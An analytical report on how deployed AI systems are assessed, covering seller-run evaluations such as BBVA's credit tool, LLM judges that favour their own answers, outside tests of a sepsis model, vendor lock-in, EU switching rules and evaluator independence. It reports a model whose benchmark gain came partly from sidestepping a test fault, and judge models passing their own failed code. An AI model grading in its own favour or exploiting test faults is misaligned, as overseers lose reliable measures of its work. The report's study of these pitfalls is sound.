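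The baseline that BBVA's new system had to beat was the bank's own unfinished tool. A bank deciding whether to buy would also want to know how its analysts do without AI, and how a rival's model does with equally skilled help. The rise from 60% to 80% combines the effects of the model, the new design and the engineer's experience. If most of the gain came from the design, BBVA could have gained about as much with another lab's model. Testing both designs on two labs' models would show whether that is true, but OpenAI has no commercial reason to do it.

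The comparison should also include cost. Adding agents to check other agents' work increases use of the model, so the new tool probably costs BBVA more per file than a version without them, and earns OpenAI more. The extra accuracy may be well worth the money, but the accuracy figure alone can't show that.

### Scores and pass marks

Accuracy usually means the share of answers that are right, which can be a poor guide to usefulness. If 50 of 1,000 loan applicants will default, a tool that approves everyone is 95% accurate. Another tool that catches 40 of the 50 but wrongly flags 150 good borrowers is 84% accurate. Most banks would learn more from the second tool, even though an engineer could truthfully report that the first is more accurate.

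The same answers can also produce different scores depending on how the engineer combines the checks. Suppose each credit report has to pass three checks, and the tool passes each check 90% of the time. Averaging the checks gives a score of 90%, but counting only the reports that pass all three gives about 73%, if the failures are unrelated.

AI systems also give different answers on different runs. If a tool had an 80% chance of getting a file right on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in three attempts 99% of the time, but all three times only 51% of the time. Anthropic's engineers recommend the first measure where one success is enough and the second where users need consistency. The second matters to a bank that needs the same answer each time the tool processes the same file.

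Faults in a test can bias the score even when engineers correct them in good faith, if they review only the failures. Suppose a tool answers 70 of 100 cases correctly, but the marking scheme wrongly fails eight of the good answers and wrongly passes eight of the 30 bad ones. The errors cancel out, so the score is correct at 70%. An engineer who reads only the failures will restore the eight good answers but miss the eight bad ones that passed. Each correction is justified, but the score rises to 78%.

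Anthropic's engineers describe a score that rose sharply after a review of the test. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. A researcher at the lab found several faults, including a marking rule that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After the lab fixed the faults and ran the model with fewer constraints, the model scored 95%. The original score was clearly too low, but a customer who saw only the 95% would not know how much of the increase came from repairing the test and how much from loosening the constraints.

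The pass mark is the score at which a system is good enough to use. The summary of the BBVA report does not give one. A score of 80% might be fine for a tool whose every answer an analyst reads, but dangerous for one that approves loans by itself. An engineer who chooses the mark after seeing the score can nearly always find one that the system meets. Time pressure makes this more likely, because close to launch an unwritten pass mark is easier to change than the launch date. An employee wrote on OpenAI's community forum that work on evals, speed and cost becomes intense when a customer is a month from going live.

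Figures can also lose their qualifications when a company publishes them. OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (2025) gives efficiency improvements in workflow tests as "80%+" at the top of the page and "up to 80%+" further down. The number is accurate for the example given, an assistant in Peru that cut the time to handle a query from about 7.5 minutes to about one, but a reader who saw only the top of the page could easily take it for the usual result.

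### When a model does the marking

A program can check whether a piece of code runs, and Anthropic calls this kind of automated check by far the best way to grade when a task allows it. It works badly for a doctor's note or a credit report, because these can be good in many ways. Human experts can grade them, but they are slow and expensive. So engineers often give the output and some criteria to a language model, which returns a score, a ranking, or a yes or no on each criterion. Sometimes the grader is the same model that produced the output, or a closely related one.

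In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that grade answers favour their own. They had eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese Qwen family, answer 620 questions that US doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without saying which model wrote them.

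A model might rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. If a model ranks its answer at 3.5 and the others rank it at 4.7 on average, the bias is 1.2 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places.

Part of the measured 1.22 places is a side effect of the method, because the seven outside judges are biased too. A judge that moves its own answer up one place pushes the other seven down by an average of a seventh of a place each. If all the judges are equally biased, each moves its own answer up by about 1.07 places compared with a neutral judge, which is still large in a field of eight.

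The bias persisted whether or not the judges used written criteria. Telling them which model had written each answer reduced it by only 0.09 places. In simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, the bias was about half as large. These comparisons are all between models, so they can't show whether a judge or its seven rivals came closer to a doctor's opinion.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, compares them with human markers. It calculates how much more a judge favors a related model's answers than humans do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges to remove any preference that AI judges share. The difference was still positive for most pairs of judges and related models.

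Precise criteria don't always solve the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or code passes a test, so they always knew the right verdict. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often a judge model passed it anyway. An unbiased judge would make this mistake equally often for its own answers and for those of unrelated models.

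On a test of following instructions, only two of the twelve judges were clearly biased towards themselves, but on code most were. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as that of unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts right, so this bias may not have caused many mistakes. But a judge can be accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes in its own favour.

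Some judges were harsher on their own answers. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the reference. GPT-5 was 54% more likely to overrate its own answers than those of unrelated models, while Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, was 29% less likely. GPT-5 scored itself about four points higher than the panel did, and the bias shifted some scores by as much as 10 points. The bias was stronger for communication and emergency referrals than for factual accuracy. It was also stronger for criteria that describe a fault, which matters at a clinic, where the most important criteria may describe faults such as leaving out an allergy.

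Judge models can also favor related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers judges that work with images, found a preference within the family in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. Using a smaller model from the same family as the judge is therefore not a reliable fix.

A panel of judge models from several families works better than a single judge. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five reduced the bias without removing it, and that the judges' quality mattered more than their variety. Leaving out the criteria on which judges disagreed also helped, but giving them more time to reason did not. The usual advice is also to check a sample of a model's marks against those of human experts. A client could ask for a rival lab's model on the panel, which would cost little compared with the deployment.

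At BBVA, the effect of this bias depends on what the checking agents did. If OpenAI's models marked the test, the 80% could be too high. If they only checked other agents inside the tool, any favouritism would let errors through, but a fair test would count those errors against the tool. The summary suggests that the agents were part of the tool, so their use alone is not a reason to doubt the figure.

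### After launch

Anthropic's engineers note that monitoring a system in use shows how it behaves but doesn't supply correct answers to check it against. User complaints are few and tend to concern severe failures. A bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was good. The easiest figures to report are about use. OpenAI's 2025 account of BBVA gave 83% weekly active usage and three hours saved per employee per week. These figures would be the same if the AI's answers were often slightly wrong and nobody noticed.

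Whoever decides what caused each failure can change the reported error rate. Suppose a clinic finds 60 bad notes among 1,000, and the seller's engineer traces 25 of them to wrong entries in the patient records. If those 25 aren't counted against the AI, its error rate falls from 6% to 3.5%. The engineer may be right to exclude them, but doctors still received 60 bad notes, and a better system might have spotted some of the wrong entries.

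Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* warns that a newer grading model can also make a system seem to improve or decline when the system hasn't changed. The article is based on a talk by the Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra, and Arize sells tools for testing and monitoring AI. A client can guard against such false trends by keeping a sample of old outputs and having the new grading model grade them again.

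### What an outsider would need

Someone who worked for neither BBVA nor OpenAI would need a good deal more than the published summary to check the 80%.

| Step | What the summary gives | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "credit risk analysis" | the exact question the tool answers |
| Test cases | nothing | the files, how the bank chose them, and whether the engineers used them while building |
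| Baseline | the bank's earlier tool, under 60% | both versions' results on the same files, and the analysts' own score |
| Scoring | "accuracy" | the marking rules, who or what applied them, and a count of each kind of error |
| Pass mark | nothing | the mark and the date the bank set it |
| After launch | nothing | the tool's logs, the answers that analysts overruled, and the later fate of the loans |

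An assessor would also need to rerun the tool, preferably on new files. Loan files are confidential, so the assessor would probably have to do this inside the bank, with BBVA's permission.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only AI companies hold the logs of what users asked, the reports of what went wrong and the internal test results, so outsiders can hardly verify safety claims. They reviewed research published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six US universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, misinformation or copyright. The universities have no AI product to protect, so their low share suggests that lack of access holds back research on deployed AI at least as much as commercial motives do.

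### When outsiders repeat a seller's test

A well-known outside test of installed AI comes from hospitals. Epic, which sells medical records software, offered a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that the model always rates a patient with sepsis above one without it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where it scored 0.63. At the alert level they studied, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

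Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Changing the alert threshold would change the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the score of 0.63, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Different patients and a different definition of sepsis could explain more of the gap.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the test counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time when it counted only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Late in a stay, the records already contain signs that doctors suspect sepsis, and the model can pick up on them. A company could honestly report either number, but a doctor who wants an early warning needs the 62% figure.

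*Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies of school programmes in a US government database. When a programme's developer had carried out or paid for the study, the average benefit to pupils was more than 50% larger than in independent studies. The researchers checked whether the developers' programmes were better and concluded that this did not explain the gap. The gap may arise because developers leave disappointing studies unpublished, or test pupils on material very close to what the programme teaches.

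The evidence on drugs and medical devices is larger, and it suggests that checking whether a company ran its trials properly can miss bias in its favour. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Yet their methods were no worse on the usual measures of quality, and they were better at hiding from participants and researchers who was getting which treatment.

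One explanation is that companies choose which treatment to compare theirs with, and at what dose, much as an AI engineer chooses a baseline. Another is that companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs they already expect to work, in which case some of the 27% reflects good judgement, not bias. These effects are hard to separate, and neither percentage indicates how much a lab's engineers might overrate their systems.

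Outsiders can repeat tests of drugs and hospital alarms because those products are much the same everywhere. But BBVA's tool is built around one bank's files and procedures, so outsiders can repeat the test of it only if BBVA invites them in.

### Why a seller's own tests are worth having

People inside a lab often find faults that an outsider would miss. When Buleandra tested a newer Claude model on data analysis, it beat its predecessor by nine points. He had good reason to like this result, but before sending it to Anthropic's research team, he read the records of what the models had done. The newer model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the test software. When he fixed the fault, much of the gain disappeared.

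Independent tests can be wrong too. Anthropic's engineers report that a benchmark from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had several misconfigured tasks. The instructions told the AI to reach a certain score, but the grading required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instructions were penalized. Faults in CORE-Bench also made a model look less capable than it was. An outside assessor with little time and limited access would probably make more mistakes of this kind than the engineers who work with the model every day.

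Realistic tests are also hard to build. Buleandra described a start-up whose AI repairs faults in computer systems. To test it, the company had to simulate a whole network, fill it with realistic data, reproduce past breakdowns and reset everything after each run. The engineers who install a system already know most of what such a test requires, and they can reuse that knowledge with other customers. OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare* describes using work with customers to define repeatable evaluations and operating standards. A small clinic could then get a test that a large hospital had helped to develop, but the test could miss anything the hospital had overlooked.

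Testing speed also matters because labs release new models every few months. Anthropic's engineers say that a team with good tests can switch to a new model within days, while a team without them can need weeks to try it out. If an outside assessor takes three months to test a system, the client may no longer be using it when the results arrive.

Labs also gain directly from finding failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices* describes deployment work as a way for OpenAI to spot weaknesses in its models. Jarvis told Ojstersek that a model in the Japanese project kept making simple mistakes when translating old code. His engineers told OpenAI's researchers exactly which tasks it struggled with and asked for more training data. He also said that engineers should aim to make themselves unnecessary, and that if a customer needs them again for the same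 problem, they probably never solved it. The risk of bad publicity gives labs another reason to be careful, at least about failures that outsiders would notice.

These are good reasons to expect a lab to look hard for faults, but not to expect it to tell the client about all of them. OpenAI's engineers report separately to its researchers and to a customer's managers, and only what they tell the managers affects the sale.

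Clients can check part of the work themselves. Anthropic's engineers think the people closest to a product's users are best placed to define success, and encourage product managers and salespeople to write test cases. A bank could go further and set aside 200 loan files that the lab's engineers never see. Two of its analysts would assess the files and agree on a pass mark, and then the finished tool would run on them once. If it scored 80%, its accuracy on similar files would probably be within six points of that. The bank would need analysts who can tell a good credit report from a bad one, and managers willing to delay the launch if the tool failed.

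## Why a deployed system is hard to replace, and what that does to assessment

A bad test result helps a customer only if the customer can act on it. A bank that tests a tool before launch can reject it and lose a few months' work. If the bank gets the same result after two years of daily use, it may have to choose between keeping a poor tool and making an expensive move to another supplier. What a customer would spend or lose in such a move is its switching cost. A customer is locked in when its switching cost is so high that it stays with a worse supplier.

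### How switching costs build up

A deployed system becomes harder to replace through ordinary engineering decisions, most of which improve it. An engineer at the clinic group writes prompts, the instructions that tell the model how to draft a visit note, and rewrites them until the model follows them reliably. By then the wording suits that particular model. If a prompt warns against guessing billing codes, a rival's model might take the warning too literally and leave out codes that the doctor had stated. The tests also become specific to the first model, because engineers add cases that it got wrong. A rival's model will fail on other cases, which the old tests may not contain.

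Engineers may also fine-tune the model by training it further on the clinic group's own notes. This changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A lab that fine-tunes one of its closed models normally lets the client use the result but not copy it. The client can keep its notes and pay to train another model on them, but it could move the fine-tuned model only if that model were based on an open-weight one, which anyone can download.

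An AI agent that works for months builds up a memory, such as notes on how each doctor likes a referral letter. It also needs permissions and connectors, the links it uses to read patient records or book appointments. If all this is on the lab's platform, the clinic group has to transfer or rebuild it when the group leaves.

Contracts and habits also make a deployed system harder to replace. A client that promises a minimum spend usually gets a lower price, but may owe the unspent amount if it leaves early. Doctors learn which parts of a note to double-check, and that knowledge may be wrong for another model. If the lab's engineers built the system, perhaps nobody at the clinic group knows how to rebuild it.

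The figures below are invented. One clinic group let the lab build everything on the lab's own platform and promised to pay $3 million, a year's model fees, if the group left. A second group planned from the start for a possible move.

| Cost of leaving | Tied closely to one lab | Built to move |
|---|---|---|
| Retuning prompts and tests | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Replacing fine-tuned weights | $1 million | none |
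| Moving memory, connectors and permissions | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Minimum spend still owed | $3 million | none |
| Retraining staff and running two systems for a while | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Total | $9 million | $2 million |

Open standards mainly help with connections. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a common way to link AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A clinic group that has connected its patient records this way can reuse the connector with another lab's model. Many suppliers also accept requests in the format that OpenAI made popular, so a programmer can sometimes try a different model by changing a few lines of code. Neither standard helps with retuning prompts, moving closed weights, cancelling a spending commitment or retraining doctors. If open standards halved the first group's bill for memory, connectors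 and permissions, its total would fall only from $9 million to $8 million.

Most of Ode's clients own their software, which also makes a system easier to replace because they can hire someone else to change the code. But code tailored to Claude still has to be adapted for another model, and a system inside an AWS account is easier to move to a new model than to a new cloud.

### What an assessment is worth to a client that is locked in

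Suppose an assessment shows for certain whether a system is bad, and the chance that it is bad is p. Staying with a bad system would lose the client an amount L, compared with a good alternative, and leaving would cost S. A client that learns its system is bad will leave if L is larger than S, and will save the difference. If S is larger, the client stays and the assessment has changed nothing. The assessment is therefore worth

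p × max(0, L − S)

where the second part means L − S, or zero if that would be negative.

Suppose each clinic group has a 20% chance of having a bad system, and keeping a bad system would cost the group $10 million. The assessment is worth $1.6 million to the group that can switch for $2 million, but only $0.2 million to the group that would pay $9 million to switch. If the assessment costs $0.5 million, only the first group will buy it, although both systems are equally likely to be bad. At that price, the assessment isn't worth buying if switching costs more than $7.5 million.

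Real assessments make mistakes, which matter more to a locked-in client. If an assessor flags 80% of bad systems and 10% of good ones, two in three flagged systems are bad, and staying with one would cost a client about $6.7 million on average. The group that can leave for $2 million would do so if its system were flagged, so the assessment is still worth about $1.1 million to it. The assessment is worth nothing to the other group, which would stay whatever the assessor found.

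An assessment also becomes less useful the later it is done. The next table assumes that a bad system costs the client $2.5 million a year, that the client will use it for four years, and that switching costs start at $2 million and rise by $2 million a year.

| When the client assesses | Loss still avoidable | Cost of leaving | Value of the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | $10 million | $2 million | $1.6 million |
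| After one year | $7.5 million | $4 million | $0.7 million |
| After two years | $5 million | $6 million | nothing |

Unfortunately, records of real use, which are the best evidence of how a system performs, only build up after launch.

Lock-in can also make the assessment more expensive. To estimate L, someone has to find out how well an alternative would do, which may mean doing part of the work of switching by getting a rival's model to run in the clinic's own system.

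### Reasons to assess a system the client will keep

The formula includes only what the client gains by leaving, but a finding can also lead to a repair. Suppose the group facing a $9 million exit could spend $1 million to fix faults that cause $6 million of the loss. The assessment would then be worth 20% of the $5 million net saving, or $1 million, which is twice its price. The client can make some repairs without the supplier. If the assessor finds that notes often leave out allergies, the clinic group can have nurses check that field.

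Larger repairs usually need the supplier, and lock-in weakens the client's bargaining position. A client that would lose $10 million by staying and $9 million by leaving will stay if the supplier offers repairs worth just over $1 million. If leaving would lose it only $2 million, the supplier would have to offer repairs worth more than $8 million. A locked-in client therefore needs another way to press for repairs, such as a contract that obliges the supplier to fix faults. The prospect of future business can also give it leverage. The Justice Department noted in 1996 that customers who couldn't move some work off IBM's mainframes still had bargaining power because they could buy their other computers elsewhere. A bank with one project on OpenAI's models and ten more planned is in a similar position.

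A bad system can also hurt people who have no say in the purchase. If it would cause another $5 million of harm to the clinic group's patients, replacing it would be worth $6 million to the patients and the group combined, after the $9 million cost of leaving. An assessment would then be worth $1.2 million to them combined, but still only $0.2 million to the group, which has to pay for it. Unless the group expects to compensate its patients, it will turn down a $0.5 million assessment that is worth more than twice its price to them combined.

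Before signing, by contrast, a careful client that expects to be locked in has more reason to test the system. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system is bad, and that its faults would become obvious soon after launch, so that a client would leave if it could. If the system is bad, a test before signing would save the easily moved group its $2 million exit cost and the tied group $9 million. Given the 20% chance, the test is worth $0.4 million to the first group and $1.8 million to the second. However, the client can test only a trial version at that point, and the supplier's engineers may be the only people who know how to test it.

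A client can also lower its switching costs in ways that make later assessment more useful. Good tests speed up a move to a lab's next model and make it easier to try a rival's. In the clinic example, the spending commitment matters more. If the contract released the first group from its $3 million commitment whenever the system failed an agreed test, leaving would cost $6 million, and an assessment would be worth $0.8 million. The group would have a reason to pay $0.5 million for one, though it would also need to settle who runs the agreed test.

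### What federal agencies did with their mainframes

*Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (Greenstein, 1990) measures lock-in among federal mainframe buyers by reconstructing their purchases from 1972 to 1983 to see how often an office went back to the supplier it already had. In industry surveys at the time, about 90% of IBM's private customers stayed with IBM, and between 60% and 80% of other makers' customers stayed with theirs. But only 56% of purchases by federal offices that used IBM alone went to IBM again. Honeywell kept 84% of its federal purchases, and Control Data kept 46%.

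Greenstein found that incompatibility between IBM's own computers explained much of the gap between IBM's figure and other makers'. Some people blamed politics, because Jack Brooks, a congressman who helped oversee government computer buying, had a reputation for delaying orders from IBM. Agencies had bought many of IBM's 1400 series machines in the early 1960s, but these were not properly compatible with System/360, the family that replaced them. Offices that already had a System/360 or its successor chose IBM about as often as other makers' customers chose their own supplier again. Offices with only older IBM machines behaved almost as if IBM had never supplied them, because they would have had to convert their programs even if they stayed with IBM.

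The same thing can happen with AI models, because labs replace them often and a client may have to retune its prompts for the lab's own new version. The formula uses the difference between the cost of leaving and the cost of staying. If staying with the lab would cost the first clinic group $3 million in rework, leaving would cost only $6 million more than staying. A forced upgrade is therefore a good time to pay for an assessment, especially one that includes rivals' models.

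Greenstein also found that whether an office had a supplier's system mattered, but how much it had spent on that system hardly did. One explanation is that switching costs come mostly from setup, such as installing an operating system and training people. If AI deployments work the same way, a client may be nearly as locked in after a small first project as after a large one.

These figures don't measure switching costs directly. An office may buy from the same supplier again because moving is expensive or because it likes the machines, and Greenstein wrote that you can't tell which from the data. Government agencies complained that the central purchasing office ignored the cost of converting programs and made them switch unnecessarily. Cabral and Greenstein (1989), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, did not find the agencies' case for counting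 these costs convincing. Counting them favours the existing supplier, which then has less reason to make a competitive bid.

Greenstein (1995), in *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors*, used the government's own studies of conversion and concluded that late-1970s mainframes had many of the features of lock-in, though other things also mattered. Greenstein (1997), in a further study under the same title, found that the main switching costs came from operating systems and application software, and that customers partly chose how dependent they became. Those who thought ahead knew that everyday decisions about how to write programs and look after equipment would affect the cost of leaving years later, and they changed their investments and management in response. At a clinic group, the lab's engineers may be making those everyday decisions.

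Some of the evidence against lock-in comes from the same researcher. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) studied large computer users, including more than half of those in the United States, as they moved from mainframes to networks of smaller machines. They rejected lock-in to a supplier as an explanation for how quickly users moved. Their earlier working paper stressed the cost of adjusting the organisation itself. A hospital that changes how its doctors write notes bears that cost whichever supplier it chooses. This is a reason not to blame the supplier for slow change, but the cost still belongs in S and still makes an assessment less useful to a client that can't manage another upheaval.

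In 1995 the Justice Department judged that users of IBM's personal computers and workstations were not locked in, because they could switch systems much more quickly and cheaply than an established mainframe customer could. An office that gives staff a general chat assistant is closer to the personal computer user, while a bank whose loan process runs through a system that a lab's engineers built is closer to the mainframe customer.

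### How often firms change AI models

Surveys suggest that few businesses that use AI leave a supplier, though many use several. In mid-2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed more than 150 technical leaders. Over the previous year, 11% had switched to another model supplier, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one, and 23% had not changed. Another venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Some said that switching was getting harder as they built systems in which AI carries out many steps.

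Like Greenstein's figures, the 11% does not show why the others stayed. Many may have been satisfied. Models were also improving every few months, so waiting for the next version was often easier than moving. The 66% at least shows that most firms could change models, since even a move to a newer model from the same lab requires some retesting.

Market shares suggest more movement than the 11% does. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose to 32%. New projects probably explain much of this, because a firm can leave its old system on OpenAI's models and build the next one on Claude. For the first clinic group, this means a large, highly competitive AI market could still contain many systems that are expensive to replace.

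There are other good reasons to think switching is easy. The leading models now perform so similarly that a client loses little quality by moving. Programs called gateways let engineers send each request to whichever supplier they choose, and AI coding tools can rewrite connectors and prompts much faster than a programmer could alone. Some deployments, such as IBM's for trivago, already use several AI providers. If these developments continue, the $9 million in the example could fall a long way, and if it did, much of the argument that lock-in weakens assessment would no longer hold.

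But using five models does not necessarily make any of a firm's systems easy to move. The firm may use one model for coding, another for customer service and a third for searching documents, each with its own prompts and connectors. With several suppliers, its staff do know more than one lab's models, and it can compare them without signing a new contract. Both surveys mainly covered firms with their own technical leaders, and both came before OpenAI and Anthropic launched their services companies. Their findings may have little bearing on a regional health system whose AI staff all work for the lab.

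### The EU's switching rules

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, already lowers some of these barriers to switching for customers of "data processing services", chiefly cloud services. Suppliers can require at most two months' notice of a switch. They then normally have 30 days to complete it, or up to seven months if they can show that 30 days is technically impossible. They must hand over the data the customer put in and the data produced by the customer's use of the service, but not their own trade secrets. They can currently charge no more for a switch than it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they can charge nothing.

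The rules are lighter for custom-built services, meaning those whose main features the supplier built mostly for one customer and doesn't sell widely from its catalogue. The supplier can still charge for a switch, and some of the rules on making services work together do not apply. It must still hand over the customer's data and tell customers before they sign which duties it is exempt from. A note-writing system that a lab's engineers build for one clinic group could well qualify. The exemption would then cover the kind of system that is hardest to replace, but not the underlying model, which the lab sells to everyone.

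The Act may not cover every such service. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, lawyers still dispute how far "data processing services" extends to software that customers use over the internet. A client may also depend on several suppliers, and Article 24, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, makes each one responsible only for its own service. If a clinic group's system uses Claude, runs on Amazon's cloud and came from Ode's engineers, none of the three suppliers has to make the whole system work elsewhere.

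Even full coverage would leave much of the clinic group's $9 million in place. A supplier has to return the patient notes, but it can probably keep its fine-tuned weights as a trade secret. It doesn't have to retune prompts for a competitor's model or retrain the client's staff.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes in its Digital Omnibus package. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission wanted to exempt custom-made services from most switching rules if the contract dated from before 12 September 2025, because renegotiating old contracts could be expensive. The rules on switching charges would still apply. Greenberg Traurig describes a similar exemption in a later compromise among EU governments, for cases where the supplier had adapted most of a standard service to one customer's needs. A second exemption covers small and medium-sized suppliers. Neither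 extends to basic computing infrastructure.

Both exemptions apply only to old contracts, so they would not help the services companies that OpenAI and Anthropic launched in May 2026. Another change in the compromise text could matter more to their clients, because it would expressly allow proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. The current Act mentions such penalties only in its introductory notes. For a client like the first clinic group, the penalty could be the largest part of the switching cost. Greenberg Traurig also noted that the text leaves unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only have its data moved.

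These changes are not yet law. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament was expected to agree its own in February, after which the final negotiations can begin (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest party group was split. The ban on switching charges will therefore almost certainly take effect in January under the original Act, with its exemption for custom-built services unchanged.

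## Who else assesses deployed AI, and how independent they are

A client that can still leave its supplier has good reason to pay for an assessment. Potential assessors differ in what they can see, who pays them and how much business they do with the labs.

| Possible assessor | What it can see | Who pays | Ties to the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own staff | the system in daily use, but not the inside of the model | the customer | usually none, though they may report to the manager who bought the system |
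| Consultancies | whatever the client opens to them | the client, sometimes with help from a lab | many are labs' partners, and some are investors |
| Accounting firms | the client's records and controls | the client | some also install the labs' models |
| Specialist evaluators | a lab's models and, since this autumn, its offices | donors or the lab | they need the lab's permission to work |
| Makers of testing tools | only what customers share with them | customers | OpenAI owns one of the best-known tools |
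| Academics | public models, or a hospital's records by agreement | universities and grants | some accept money or free model use from labs |
| Regulators | whatever the law lets them demand | taxpayers | few, though some public bodies run joint projects with labs |

The customer's own staff come closest to combining good access with independence from the labs. In 2011, US bank regulators advised banks to have models checked by people who had not built them. Large banks have teams for this, but regional health systems rarely have comparable staff.

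### Consultancies and accounting firms

A client without its own specialists would normally hire a consultancy to assess an AI system, and most of the large consultancies now do business with the labs. Bain & Company, which owns part of OpenAI's Deployment Company, joined the top tier of Anthropic's partner network in August. That tier requires 1,000 certified practitioners, according to Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026), and Bain has given Claude to its 19,000 employees. A hospital group that hired Bain to assess its AI system would be hiring a partner of Anthropic if the builder was Ode, Anthropic's services venture, and a part-owner of the builder if it was OpenAI's Deployment Company.

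Accounting firms sell assurance, a formal opinion on whether a company's claims are true, and some now offer it for AI systems. They have long experience of judging companies that pay them, but they also install AI. Anthropic's *Service partners* lists Deloitte, for example. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars accounting firms from designing financial information systems for listed companies they audit. The rule protects the accounts, but it doesn't stop a firm that installs Claude for some clients from giving assurance on a Claude system at another.

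### Accenture inside Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside the lab, an arrangement Anthropic calls embedded evaluation. Outside evaluators get access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training and question staff directly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It will red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses), assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

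Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this, an average of at least $200 million a year. For comparison, the nonprofit evaluator METR, one of the better-funded organisations of its kind, reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

Accenture now judges Claude's safety, but it was already selling Claude and helping clients install it and measure its value. Under a December 2025 deal, as Anthropic described it, about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude, some of them as forward deployed engineers, and a new business group would build its practice around the model. The companies also planned a joint product to help a client's technology chief measure how much Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, raises productivity. Accenture is also Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude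 Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In March, Accenture forecast that its work with newer AI and data partners, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, would more than double, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026). On its website, Accenture offers clients "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" and less risk. If Faculty's evaluators found that Claude was riskier than people thought, Accenture's consultants would have a harder time selling it.

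Anthropic has announced some safeguards, but for now it pays for the evaluation itself. It wrote that pooled or government money would be better and that neither source exists yet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from October, adds two evaluators besides Accenture. They are METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats. Under the update's test of independence, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic acknowledged in September that it was still working out many of the details, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

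Accenture would pass the financial part of that test easily. Its revenue was $18 billion in a single quarter, so even all of Anthropic's $1 billion would be about 0.3% of its revenue over the five years. It would fail a stricter test that appeared on the same day as the partnership. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks labs not to use evaluators that do other significant business with them.

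The stricter test fits the problem better, because Accenture could survive losing Anthropic but still gains when Claude sells. If a tenth of the 30,000 trained staff worked full time on Claude projects and each brought in $200,000 a year, the total would be $600 million a year, three times what Anthropic expects to spend on evaluation capacity. The one-tenth share and the $200,000 are guesses, but the deployment business is very likely worth more to Accenture than evaluation. Some of the letter's signatories run organisations that could compete for the evaluation work, so they benefit from a rule that excludes Accenture. I still think the rule is reasonable, whoever proposed it.

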